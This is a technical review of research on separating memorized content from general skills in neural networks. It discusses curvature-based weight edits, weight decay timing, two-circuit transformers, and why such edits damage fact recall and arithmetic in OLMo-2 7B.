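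The other important setting is the regularization strength λ, a penalty on large weights. As λ approaches zero, the network can store every fact as long as b is positive. A higher λ makes it forget some of them. For training on squared error, the value that gives the best accuracy on new inputs is

$$\lambda_{\text{best}}=\max\left\{a\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)-b,\;0\right\}$$

With 10 percent facts and a equal to 1, this gives three cases:

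| Room for exceptions (b) | Best λ | Effect of forgetting facts through a higher λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Improves the rule until λ reaches 0.44 |
| 0.94 | 0 | No improvement, and the rule is already as good as this method can make it |
| 1.5 | 0 | Makes the rule worse, though it was already below the best achievable |

Forgetting improves the rule only when the network has too little room for exceptions. If half of the labels were random, forgetting would help until b reached about 5.3.

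Raising λ affects how the network learns the rule as well as the facts, so it differs from removing the facts from a trained network. Farné and colleagues do not try such an edit, but their equations suggest that deleting the squared term after training would make the network lose many of the facts. Predictions on new inputs would barely change, because that term hardly affects them. The deletion would not improve the rule, since any error that the random labels had caused in the linear term would remain. In linear models of noise removal, by contrast, an edit can improve the rule itself.

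Farné and colleagues also trained networks on real photographs, with cats and dogs labeled by a consistent rule and 1,228 automobiles labeled at random. They froze each trained network and refitted only its output layer at different values of λ. In a four-layer network, the output layer that best distinguished new cats from new dogs still gave every automobile its random label. A two-layer network reached its best accuracy only with some loss of recall of the random labels.

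Merullo's image classifier, by contrast, became more accurate after it lost the wrong labels it had memorized. One likely reason is that those labels were for the same classes as the test images, while random labels on automobiles need not interfere with recognizing cats and dogs. Farné and colleagues leave open how deeper networks come to generalize while keeping memorized content, and whether that content is stored in particular parts of the network.

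### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Language models provide another kind of evidence that memory and reasoning depend on each other. Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps them even with questions that only require remembering a fact.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article text that preceded it, and as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent of them without intermediate steps. With those steps, models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had missed. The gains were largest for rare facts and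 for questions that reversed the order in which the article presented the fact.

Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that intermediate steps raised recall on TriviaQA from 45.2 to 60.1 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 41.4 to 55.1 percent for Olmo-3-7B. Further training that rewarded correct trivia answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's score to 70.0 percent.

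Some of this benefit has little to do with reasoning in the ordinary sense. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's intermediate steps with the words "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6 percent with direct answers to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. The extra tokens apparently gave the model more computation before answering. Ma and Hewitt likewise found that their training did not consistently improve the quality of the model's reasoning, and that the model often just stated the right answer sooner.

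The content of the intermediate steps matters too. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name when it answered directly but the right one after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from such steps, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question. This provided most of the benefit of the steps even when they were turned off. When the steps included an invented fact, the final answer was correct 26.4 percent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 41.4 percent when all the facts were true. The gap shrank but remained when they compared answers to the same question, so harder questions explain only part of the original gap.

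Removing some facts could therefore make others harder to recall, even if they were still in the weights. This remains a prediction, because none of these studies removed anything from a model.

### Needing a memory does not fix where it is stored

Theorems by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues describe what an accurate model must retain, whatever the learning method. A program that kept its rules in one file and its exceptions in another would satisfy them as well as a network that mixed the two in every weight. The kernel version of the rules-and-facts model is an example of such separation, since it needs both terms of its similarity function but uses them for different purposes. The theorems therefore support the claim that removing memorized detail lowers accuracy even when the separation is perfect, but not the broader view that memorization and reasoning share machinery.

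*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that even in language models, storing a fact differs from retrieving it. The study compared models trained to reason with versions trained only to follow instructions. On questions about medical codes, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 led by 23.7 points. The lead shrank to 7.5 points when the prompt told both versions to work down the hierarchy of codes, so the instruction-following version must have already stored many of the answers. The two versions' internal signals stayed similar for statements of fact, such as what a code refers to, but diverged for questions about the same facts. Training seems to have changed how the models retrieve facts more than how they represent them.

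How much removing memorized detail hurts performance also depends on the task. In Feldman's theory, generalization means accuracy on new cases drawn from the same mixture as the training data, including rare ones. The theory does not cover a puzzle whose rules and facts are all in the prompt. If the prompt in Zhou's addition task gave the value of each unfamiliar character, a network that could use this information would not need to have memorized the values.

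## When the separation appears in small networks and when it fails

Small networks allow a stricter test of whether curvature separates memorized from general content, because researchers can plant the memorized examples themselves and calculate the curvature exactly. Bernstein and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers and small transformers. The separation appeared only in some layers, and it depended on which examples they used to measure the curvature.

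### Random images and wrong labels

Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a classifier with 20 layers, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. For one network, they added 500 images of random noise. Each image had the same mean and variance as the photographs in one class but a random label, so the network could only memorize it. For another, they put wrong labels on 10 percent of the photographs. Both networks learned to reproduce every training label.

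The researchers then edited one layer at a time. They kept only the k directions of highest curvature, as in the curvature edit on language models, but ranked them by the layer's exact Fisher information instead of the K-FAC estimate.

In the first layer of the network with random images, about 45 directions were enough to bring accuracy on training and new photographs close to its maximum. A standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights in this layer, so 45 is roughly a tenth of the directions. The edited network recognized fewer than 30 percent of the random images, down from 100 percent. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10 percent right, so some of the memorization probably survived.

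In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and on random images rose together as the researchers kept more directions, and no value of k separated the two. They attribute this to the network representing both kinds of image similarly by this point. If the earlier layers have already turned a noise image labeled "ship" into a signal like a real ship's, the last layer can use the same weights for both. Feldman and Zhang's experiment with a frozen network also suggested that most memorization happens before the last layer.

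This seems to conflict with the results from Merullo and colleagues' vision transformer, where the separation was clearest in the first and last MLP layers. In the last MLP layer, the tenth of directions with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorized ones. But that layer comes before the one that produces the class scores, while the last layer of ResNet-20 produces them directly. The two results may therefore describe different stages of processing.

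### Which examples measure the curvature

For the network with wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature once on correctly labeled photographs only and once on a sample of the whole training set. The choice made little difference in the first layer, where the high-curvature directions favored correct labels both times but did not completely remove the wrong ones.

The choice of images used to compute the curvature mattered much more in the third-to-last layer. With curvature from correctly labeled photographs, the edited network reached nearly its full accuracy on new images before it had recovered all the wrong labels. It also gave many of the mislabeled images their true labels. The separation was weaker with curvature from the whole training set. The separation failed when the researchers ranked the directions of all layers together.

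The reason lies in how the Fisher information averages over examples. With 10 percent wrong labels, the matrix for the whole training set is

$$F_{\text{all}}=0.9\,F_{\text{correct}}+0.1\,F_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose that 10% of images are mislabeled, and that a general direction has a curvature of 1 for every image, while a direction that mainly serves the wrong labels has a curvature of 0.1 for correctly labeled images and 15 for mislabeled ones. On correctly labeled images alone, the general direction has the higher curvature. But averaged over all images, the other direction has a curvature of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.59 and ranks first. An edit that keeps the directions with the highest average curvature would therefore keep the memorized labels.

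This example assumes that many mislabeled images depend on the same direction. A direction used by only one of the 5,000 would still rank low. To test how much images share directions, Bernstein and colleagues calculated the Fisher information for a single image and removed the directions that mattered most to it. Removing nine directions for one random image lowered accuracy on all the random images from 100 to 75.6 percent, but on new photographs only from 84.3 to 83.4 percent. The random images evidently shared directions much more with one another than with photographs.

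The result was different for mislabeled photographs. Removing the nine directions that mattered most to one of them left 99.8 percent of all the wrong labels in place, but the targeted photograph was then more likely to receive its true label than its false one. So the directions that matter most to one mislabeled photograph matter little to the others, and the mixing may come from many small overlaps.

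A further measurement supports this interpretation. In the first layer of the network with random images, photographs contributed most to the high-curvature directions and random images to the low-curvature ones. In the network with wrong labels, mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature. A photograph of a cat labeled "truck" still looks like a cat, so it activates the same features as other cat photographs.

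These results are mildly encouraging for language models. If memorized passages made up only a small part of the text Merullo and colleagues used to measure curvature, their ranking was closer to one computed from clean data. Their vision transformer experiment also shows that an edit can work despite contamination. They measured curvature on 10,000 training images, about 1,000 of which would have had wrong labels if the sample was typical, and the edit still removed most of the memorized labels.

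### Recovering a skill that overfitting had hidden

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether an edit could restore a general skill that a model had partly lost. The skill was in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), a model can infer that the output is three times the input and answer 12 for the input 4.

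In the experiment, each input was a list of five numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them. A transformer with three blocks saw 20 input-output pairs per prompt. The weighted sums came from a fixed set of training rules. When this set was small, the model first got better at rules outside it, then got worse at them as it memorized the training rules. The model never saw a rule written out, so it memorized a pattern behind many prompts rather than any particular text.

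The researchers then kept only the high-curvature directions of one component at a time. Doing this to the second block's MLP layer made the model better at new rules and worse at the training rules. It closed about half of the gap between the final model and the best earlier version. The same edit to any other component, including the second block's attention layer, made the model worse at both kinds of rule.

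This is direct evidence that removing memorized content can improve a general skill without further training. In practice, though, an engineer who had saved the earlier version could get better results by using that instead. Finding which component to edit also requires examples of new rules.

### A linear model of why deletion helps

To explain the improvement, Bernstein and colleagues analyzed a simple linear model. Each training example has r informative features, and each of these determines one label of +1 or −1. It also has d "barcode" features, random numbers with a variance of 1 that help to identify the example but are unrelated to its labels. The training data flip each label with probability ρ. The recorded label is then

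$$\tilde y=(1-2\rho)\,y+\xi,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\xi)=4\rho(1-\rho)$$

where y is the true label and ξ is noise with an average of zero. If ρ is 10 percent, the recorded label is 0.8 times the true one plus noise with a variance of 0.36.

The gain from deleting the barcode weights follows in four steps:

1. Fitting the model to n examples by least squares gives the informative features weights that predict about 0.8y. The noise remains.
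2. In a finite training set, some barcode features happen to correlate with the noise. The fit gives them weights that reproduce part of it, which is the model's form of memorization.
3. A new example has a new barcode that is unrelated to its labels. The barcode weights therefore only add error, and because the barcode features are independent with a variance of 1, the added squared error equals the sum of the squared barcode weights.
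4. The informative features use up r of the n dimensions in the data, leaving n − r for the barcodes to fit. Averaging the squared weights over random barcodes and noise gives the gain from deletion:

$$\Delta R=\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

Here Tr(Σ) is the noise variance summed over all the labels. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the second factor is 100 ÷ 889, or about 0.11. With 500 barcode features it is 500 ÷ 489, or about 1.02. With 900 it is about 10.1, because the model then has almost enough barcode features to fit all the noise. The formula applies only when n − r is greater than d + 1.

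The gain arises because the barcode weights affect every new prediction, unlike the part of Farné and colleagues' rules-and-facts model that stores exceptions.

The formula also assumes that the editor knows which features are barcodes. An edit based on curvature has to guess. In this linear model, the curvature of a direction depends on how strongly the corresponding feature varies in the training data, so a weak but useful feature looks much like a barcode. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a useful feature stands out reliably only if its variance exceeds

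$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

This threshold is 1.32 with 100 barcode features and 1.71 with 500. Below it, the estimated directions mix the useful feature with barcodes, and deleting low-curvature directions removes some of both.

Suppose 10 percent of labels are wrong, and one of the ten useful features is so weak that the edit deletes it along with the barcodes. The model can then no longer predict the corresponding label. By a rough calculation, its squared error on that label rises from (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to 1.

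| Wrong labels | Barcode features | Gain from deleting the barcodes | Cost of losing one useful feature | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.04 | 1.00 | Worse |
| 1% | 500 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Worse |
| 10% | 100 | 0.40 | 0.96 | Worse |
| 10% | 500 | 3.68 | 0.96 | Better |

Bernstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller analysis that allows directions to mix. Keeping every direction gives the highest accuracy when few labels are wrong, but keeping an intermediate number is best when many are. An editor cannot tell a weak but useful feature from noise by its curvature alone, much as a learner in Feldman's theory cannot tell a rare but useful example from an oddity.

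### Two circuits for the same prediction

Deletion can restore a general solution only if the network still contains one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced both a general and a memorizing solution inside a two-block transformer. They trained it on sequences from K different Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of 100 probabilities for moving between them.

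The network can predict the next state in two ways. It can count which states have followed the current one so far in the prompt, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's table from its weights. The second method needs a shorter prompt, but it fails on chains outside the training set.

| Component | Counting circuit | Recognition circuit |
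|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | Looks at the previous state | Looks at the previous state |
| First MLP layer | Not essential | Turns each pair of neighboring states into a code |
| Second attention layer | Finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed | Averages the codes over the whole sequence |
| Second MLP layer | Not essential | Combines the average with the current state to retrieve the stored probabilities |

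To check the recognition circuit, Gibson and colleagues took the average the network had computed for a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table, so the average identifies the chain.

The two circuits share their first step, so disabling the first attention layer's focus on the previous state would damage both. Deleting what the second MLP layer stores should do less harm to counting. This fits Bernstein and colleagues' finding that only an MLP layer in the middle of their transformer was worth editing, although their model was learning a different task.

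The number of chains determines which circuit develops. With fewer than about 94, the network starts memorizing before the counting circuit has formed. Between about 94 and 7,000, it learns to count first and later switches to recognition. Above about 7,000, it cannot reliably store the tables and continues to count. Gibson and colleagues estimated this upper threshold by extrapolating from smaller numbers of chains.

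The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the counting circuit relative to how quickly it memorizes. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random starting weights on 94 chains, some formed the counting circuit early and others never did. Making the counting circuit slower to learn roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network each chain's identity, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold depends mainly on capacity, especially on how many numbers the average contains and how complex the second MLP layer is.

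In networks that learn to count and later memorize, the second attention layer stops matching earlier occurrences of the current state and instead averages over the whole sequence, so training seems to dismantle the counting circuit. If so, deleting the memorized tables would leave the network unable to do either task. In Bernstein's regression model, an edit with no further training recovered some of the general solution, so the model must have kept at least part of it. Gibson and colleagues did not try such an edit, which would directly test whether the counting circuit survives.

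They also found that the recognition circuit does not always memorize. If the average has room for about 100 numbers, enough to hold a whole table, and the network trains on enough chains, the same steps produce correct predictions for new chains. Someone editing the weights therefore cannot conclude from a circuit's form alone that it contains memories.

### How the timing of weight decay affects the outcome

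Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, examined how training leads to either a memorizing or a general solution. The task uses 16 symbols and eight fixed ways of shuffling them. Given a symbol and two shuffles, a small transformer has to state where the symbol ends up after both. The network trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of shuffles. A network that has learned the individual shuffles can combine them to solve the other 19 pairs, which a network that has stored a separate table for each training pair cannot do.

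Ali trained the networks for 20,000 steps and changed only when weight decay was active. When it was active for a quarter of training, it was four times as strong, so the total amount stayed the same. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15.1% |
| All 20,000 | 91.2% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15.1% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93.1% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 73.5% |

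The same amount of weight decay can therefore lead to either solution, depending on when it is applied. Accuracy also changed sharply with the start of the early period. Starting at step 100 instead of step 0 raised average accuracy to about 61 percent, and starting at step 400 raised it to 93 percent.

Ali's results do not support the conclusion that weight decay during the first quarter of training has no effect. Weight decay fails when applied from step 0 to 5,000 but works when applied from step 400 to 5,400. These periods share 4,600 steps, so the difference must come from the 400 steps at either end. Strong weight decay at the start may do harm, or the steps just after 5,000 may be decisive. A run with weight decay from step 400 to 5,000 would help distinguish these explanations.

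Ali's theory compares two parts of a simplified network. One stores a separate matrix for each pair of shuffles. The other multiplies two shared matrices, so the gradient for each depends on the size of the other, which is small at first. The ratio of their learning speeds is

$$\frac{\text{speed of the lookup part}}{\text{speed of the shared part}}=\frac{d}{\gamma^2}$$

where d is the width of the network and γ sets the size of its starting weights. With the experiment's width of 64 and a γ of 0.8, the lookup part learns 100 times as fast. Weight decay can then shrink the lookup tables while the shared part is still growing.

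The theory explains why memorization can get ahead of the general solution, but it models that solution poorly. In Ali's formula, the shared part applies one matrix to the symbol and multiplies the result by a single number that depends on the pair of shuffles. Changing that number cannot produce a different shuffle for each pair, so this part could not solve the task. The theorem about early weight decay also covers only periods of decay that end before about step 500, and the period that failed lasted until step 5,000.

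The experimental results hold up under some changes. With a simpler training algorithm, applying weight decay from step 5,000 to 10,000 gave 99 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent for the early period and 52 percent for constant weight decay. With four layers instead of two, applying it in the middle periods gave only 46 to 54 percent, and individual runs varied widely, while constant weight decay gave 15 percent.

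Other tasks did not show the effect. Networks trained on addition with remainders often generalize long after they have fitted the training data. Ali's networks generalized on this task after about 700 steps with constant weight decay, and after about 3,500 when Ali limited weight decay to part of training. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that on arithmetic tasks with wrong labels, stronger weight decay generally sped up generalization with two training algorithms but did not clearly do so with a third. On SCAN, which tests whether a model can use a familiar command in new combinations, Ali's networks did not find the general solution under any schedule.

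These results suggest that a network trained without weight decay that scores 15 percent on new pairs may have no general solution for an edit to uncover. They also suggest that the sharper separation Merullo and colleagues found under stronger weight decay may reflect what the network learned as well as how it arranged that learning in its weights. Ali did not look for the two solutions in the trained weights, so this remains a guess.

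### What would settle the question for large language models

Patterns found in small networks may not carry over to larger or different ones. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the differences between layers may change in larger models, and that their method ignores interactions between layers. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) compares curvature with the strength of the gradient along the same direction. When the gradient is twice as strong, the curvature is typically about four times as large in the layers of image classifiers such as ResNet, but only about twice as large in a small transformer. The same cutoff may therefore remove quite different parts of a layer in the two kinds of network.

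The effect of weight decay may also change with model size. Eichin and colleagues found that training and weight decay caused weaker forgetting in the lower layers of larger Pythia models. In the largest ones, which had up to 6.9 billion weights, weight decay even slightly favored memorization on average. Most of the mechanisms for memorizing text seemed to form early in training, alongside general language ability.

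Researchers could test the separation directly by planting known passages in the training text of language models of several sizes and varying how often each passage appears. They could then measure curvature in every layer, once on text that includes the passages and once on text without them. If only the measurement on text without the passages separated them, anyone editing the weights would need to know what the model had memorized before ranking its directions. If both measurements separated the passages, and this held in larger models, the evidence that the separation is a general property of trained networks would be much stronger.

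Researchers could use saved versions from earlier in training to study hidden skills. If a model once solved a kind of problem but lost the ability while memorizing examples of it, they could test whether an edit brings the skill back, as it partly did in the regression model. The linear model also gives a reason to track skills that matter but appear rarely in the text used to measure curvature, since a curvature edit is most likely to remove these as if they were noise.

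## Why removing memorized text also damages facts and arithmetic

The curvature edit keeps the weight directions that matter for a lot of text and removes the rest, so it can remove rarely used skills along with memorized passages. In OLMo-2 7B, the edit damaged both fact recall and arithmetic but had little effect on most logic puzzles. The loss of arithmetic is harder to explain than the loss of facts, since adding two numbers seems more like following a rule than remembering text.

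### What the edited model could still do

Merullo and colleagues compared the model's scores before and after the edit on several groups of tasks:

| Group | What the model has to do | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Solve puzzles or apply rules given in the prompt | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | Find the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page, 76.0% → 72.0% |
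| Closed-book questions | Recall facts from the weights | 74–86% | PopQA, 80.7% → 59.8% |
| Mathematics | Solve word problems and bare sums | 66–74% | GSM8K, 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Recitation | Continue memorized text exactly | 3–16% | Historical quotations, 99.9% → 16.1% |

The edit lowered the model's TriviaQA score by 13.2 points, from 78.0 to 64.8 percent, when the model answered without the Wikipedia page, but by only 4 points when it had the page. The edit therefore damaged stored facts much more than reading comprehension.

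The mathematics group includes SimpleMath, a set of two-digit additions and subtractions that Merullo and colleagues generated. Each prompt contains five solved examples and no other text, so the task requires almost no reading.

### A calculation error in an otherwise correct solution

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models use identical words to work out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. Both then write the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model answers 260 and the edited one answers 220.

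Goodfire takes this and similar examples as a sign that the lower mathematics scores come largely from arithmetic errors. But some of the edited model's solutions differ more from the original, and Merullo and colleagues do not report what share of the new mistakes were calculation errors. Giving the edited model a calculator would show how much of the drop in scores these errors explain.

A modest loss of accuracy on each calculation could explain the drop on GSM8K. If a problem takes three calculations and the edited model gets each one right 87 percent as often as before, it will solve 0.87³, or 66 percent, as many problems, which matches the share it kept. But the model also lost at least a quarter of its score on single sums, so the number of steps is not the only cause.

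Results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also suggest that calculation was the main weakness. The mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while computer science barely changed, going from 26.1 to 26.3 percent. Business, chemistry and physics, which often require calculation, lost 3.7 to 5.7 points, and psychology gained a point. The computer science set has only about 400 questions, though, so a loss of two or three points could go undetected.

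### Rare facts suffered most

The closed-book tasks include Relations, which tests 26 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. The edit lowered the overall score from 74.9 to 64.4 percent. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by a few points at most, but accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest kinds, fell by 78 percent of its original value.

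This pattern fits the earlier argument that rarely used directions have low average curvature. But the ranking of facts by frequency is rough, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data and measures how regularly that model encoded each kind of fact, which tends to increase with frequency. Some kinds of fact are also easier to guess than others. A country's largest city is often its capital, for example, but a chief executive's name is hard to guess. Comparing facts about the chief executives of famous and obscure companies would better test the effect of frequency.

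Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly different tasks activate the two ends of the curvature ranking in the edited layers. Memorized text activated the bottom half about 1.6 times as strongly as science questions that came with a relevant fact. SimpleMath and closed-book trivia resembled memorized text more closely. Arithmetic therefore seems to use the directions that the edit removes.

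Such comparisons can depend on prompt format. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 24 benchmarks by the share of near-zero values in a model's internal signals. When they ended every prompt with the same word, the new ranking correlated only 0.37 with the original. A prompt of bare sums looks very different from a science question, so the curvature comparison needs a similar control.

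### Four explanations for the loss of arithmetic

Even if arithmetic depends on low-curvature directions, it could do so for several reasons:

1. The model has memorized individual sums, much as it has memorized facts.
2. It combines many narrow rules, each of which applies to some sums.
3. It has a precise general method for adding, which most text does not require.
4. Exact answers are fragile, so any edit that disturbed the model as much would do similar damage.

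More than one of these could be true. Merullo and colleagues leave the question open.

#### Narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues present the best evidence for narrow rules. They gave a model one arithmetic prompt, replaced a component's signal with the signal from another prompt, and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 MLP neurons (1.5 percent) in each middle and later layer were enough for the model to answer correctly.

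Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one recognizable pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Another might respond to any even first number. Each neuron has only a small effect, but together they make 158 the most likely answer.

For each prompt, they also switched off neurons whose patterns applied to it and, as a control, the same number of neurons whose patterns did not. Switching off the neurons that applied lowered accuracy much more. At least in the models they tested, this is evidence against the idea that each sum is memorized individually, and against the idea that removing any neurons would hurt accuracy equally.

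The original model had enough relevant neurons even when it answered wrongly, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on average. An edit could therefore cause errors by removing a few neurons' contributions, even if most survived.

#### A precise general method

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified mechanism. They found that models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

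$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right],\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

Each circle works like a clock face with T marks. Adding 7 and 8 on the ten-mark clock moves the hand 7 marks and then 8 more, ending at 5, the last digit of 15. On the hundred-mark clock, the hand ends at 15, but the marks are so close together that a small error gives the wrong number. Using several clocks makes the answer more reliable.

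In GPT-J, removing this representation did about as much damage as removing the layer's entire signal for the number. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to solve 80 percent of the problems. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and their evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found 28 neurons in one layer of that model that help it add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the relevant part of the model's internal signal into an ordinary addition prompt, it usually answered 14 or, as a side effect, 114.

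Even when the model had answered a question about months wrongly, the transferred signal produced the correct sum in 63 percent of trials. For twenty months after October, that sum is 10 + 20 = 30. A memorized list of answers about months would not contain the number 30. The model might still have memorized ordinary sums and reused them, but the 28 neurons fall into groups that match the different clocks, which suggests that the model calculates the sums.

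The narrow-rules account and the clock account may overlap. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it could also be part of the ten-mark clock. The two accounts differ on whether such neurons work together as a method that covers all numbers.

A general method for addition could rank low in curvature if few tokens require addition, because averaging lowers its curvature just as it does for a memorized passage. A skill can therefore rank low because it is rarely needed, even if it is not memorized.

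If OLMo-2 7B does addition the way Llama3.1-8B does, the edited model may still compute the correct sum and then fail to output it. The addition neurons in Llama3.1-8B are in layer 18, and later layers turn the sum into an answer. The curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has the same number of layers.

#### Fragile exact answers

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how a small disturbance can turn a nearly correct calculation into a wrong answer. Their analysis of Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers suggests that the model estimates the amount to carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

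In 343 + 274 + 173, the tens digits add up to 18 and the units digits to 10. The amount carried into the hundreds column is therefore 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9, which rounds down to 1 and gives the correct total of 790. If noise pushes the model's estimate of this amount above 2, the model writes 8 in the hundreds place instead of 7. Wen and colleagues estimate that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which gives a 2.3 percent chance of this error. If an edit doubled the noise, the chance would rise to 16 percent.

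Errors clustered near these thresholds. When the researchers read the column sum from the model's internal signals and supplied the true carry, the share of correct digits rose from about 86 to 96 percent. They also pushed the signals toward a different carry, and answers near a threshold changed after a smaller push than answers farther away. They did not change any weights, so these results support the fragility explanation only indirectly.

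For the curvature edit, the nearest thing to a control is BalancedSubnet, which raised perplexity slightly more:

| Task | Original | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 45.6% | 39.6% |
| Word sorting | 13.6% | 0.4% | 13.6% |
| PopQA | 80.7% | 77.9% | 59.8% |

The curvature edit did much more harm than BalancedSubnet on GSM8K, multistep arithmetic and PopQA, which suggests that it caused more than general damage. Object counting doesn't support this, because BalancedSubnet did nearly as much harm there. Word sorting also requires an exact answer, but the curvature edit left that score unchanged.

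However, BalancedSubnet targets selected weights and changed the model's ordinary predictions less, so it is not equivalent to a random edit of the same size. Merullo and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen directions and no task scores for singular-value truncation, so they cannot rule out the fragility explanation.

### How much reasoning survived

Whether the edit preserved reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Wang and colleagues include calculation and tracking changing information, along with inference and comparison. By that definition, the edit badly damaged one kind of reasoning, calculation. Merullo and colleagues make the narrower claim that the edit preserved reasoning on logical tasks that do not involve numbers.

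Some of those tasks could not have revealed much damage, because the original model did little better than guessing. The table shows scores on parts of BIG-Bench Hard:

| Task | Guessing | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting three objects in order from clues | 33% | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Putting five objects in order from clues | 20% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Deciding whether someone tells the truth | 50% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
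| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 50% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | 50% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Tracking five objects as people swap them | 20% | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Deciding whether a route returns to its start | 50% | 70.8% | 62.4% |

The first four tasks are good evidence that some logical skills survived, because the original model scored well above the guessing rate and the edited model did at least as well. The scores for judging arguments and tracking objects are weak evidence either way. On the route task, the edited model kept 88 percent of the original score but only 60 percent of the original margin above the guessing rate. That task often requires counting steps, so the loss may again come from arithmetic.

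The improvement on Boolean expressions is small and could be due to chance. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so the edited model answered only 12 more correctly. The example that Merullo and colleagues give of better reasoning is also flawed. For "False or not (True) and False", both models state the correct order of operations, but then evaluate "False or not (True)" first and wrongly get True. The original model then replaces "and" with "or" and answers True. The edited model keeps "and", so it evaluates "True and False" and reaches the correct answer, False, despite its earlier mistakes.

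Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how well a model reasons. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply on science questions for all six models they tested, and on mathematics questions for most of them. Adding "none of the above" to the science questions as an extra wrong option had little effect, so the models evidently relied on seeing the correct answer among the options. Running this test before and after the curvature edit would show whether the preserved logic scores also depend on seeing the correct answer.

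### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a decisive experiment, researchers would remove randomly chosen directions from the same three layers of OLMo-2 7B until the model's next-token predictions had changed as much as they do after the curvature edit. They would repeat this many times, then test the models produced by both kinds of edit on every two-digit addition. Because OLMo-2's training data are public, they could also count how often each sum appears there.

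| Explanation | Damage from random edits | Sums most likely to fail after the curvature edit |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized sums | Smaller | Those that appear least often in the training text |
| Narrow rules | Smaller | Groups with a common feature, such as results in one range |
| Precise general method | Smaller | Sums of all kinds, with regular errors such as answers off by 10 |
| Fragile exact answers | About equal | Those where the original model only narrowly preferred the correct answer |

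The researchers should also try to read each sum from the activations entering layer 23. These are identical in the original and edited models for the same prompt, because the edit changes nothing before that layer. If the correct sum is already there, the edited model can still add, and the edit has damaged its ability to output the result.

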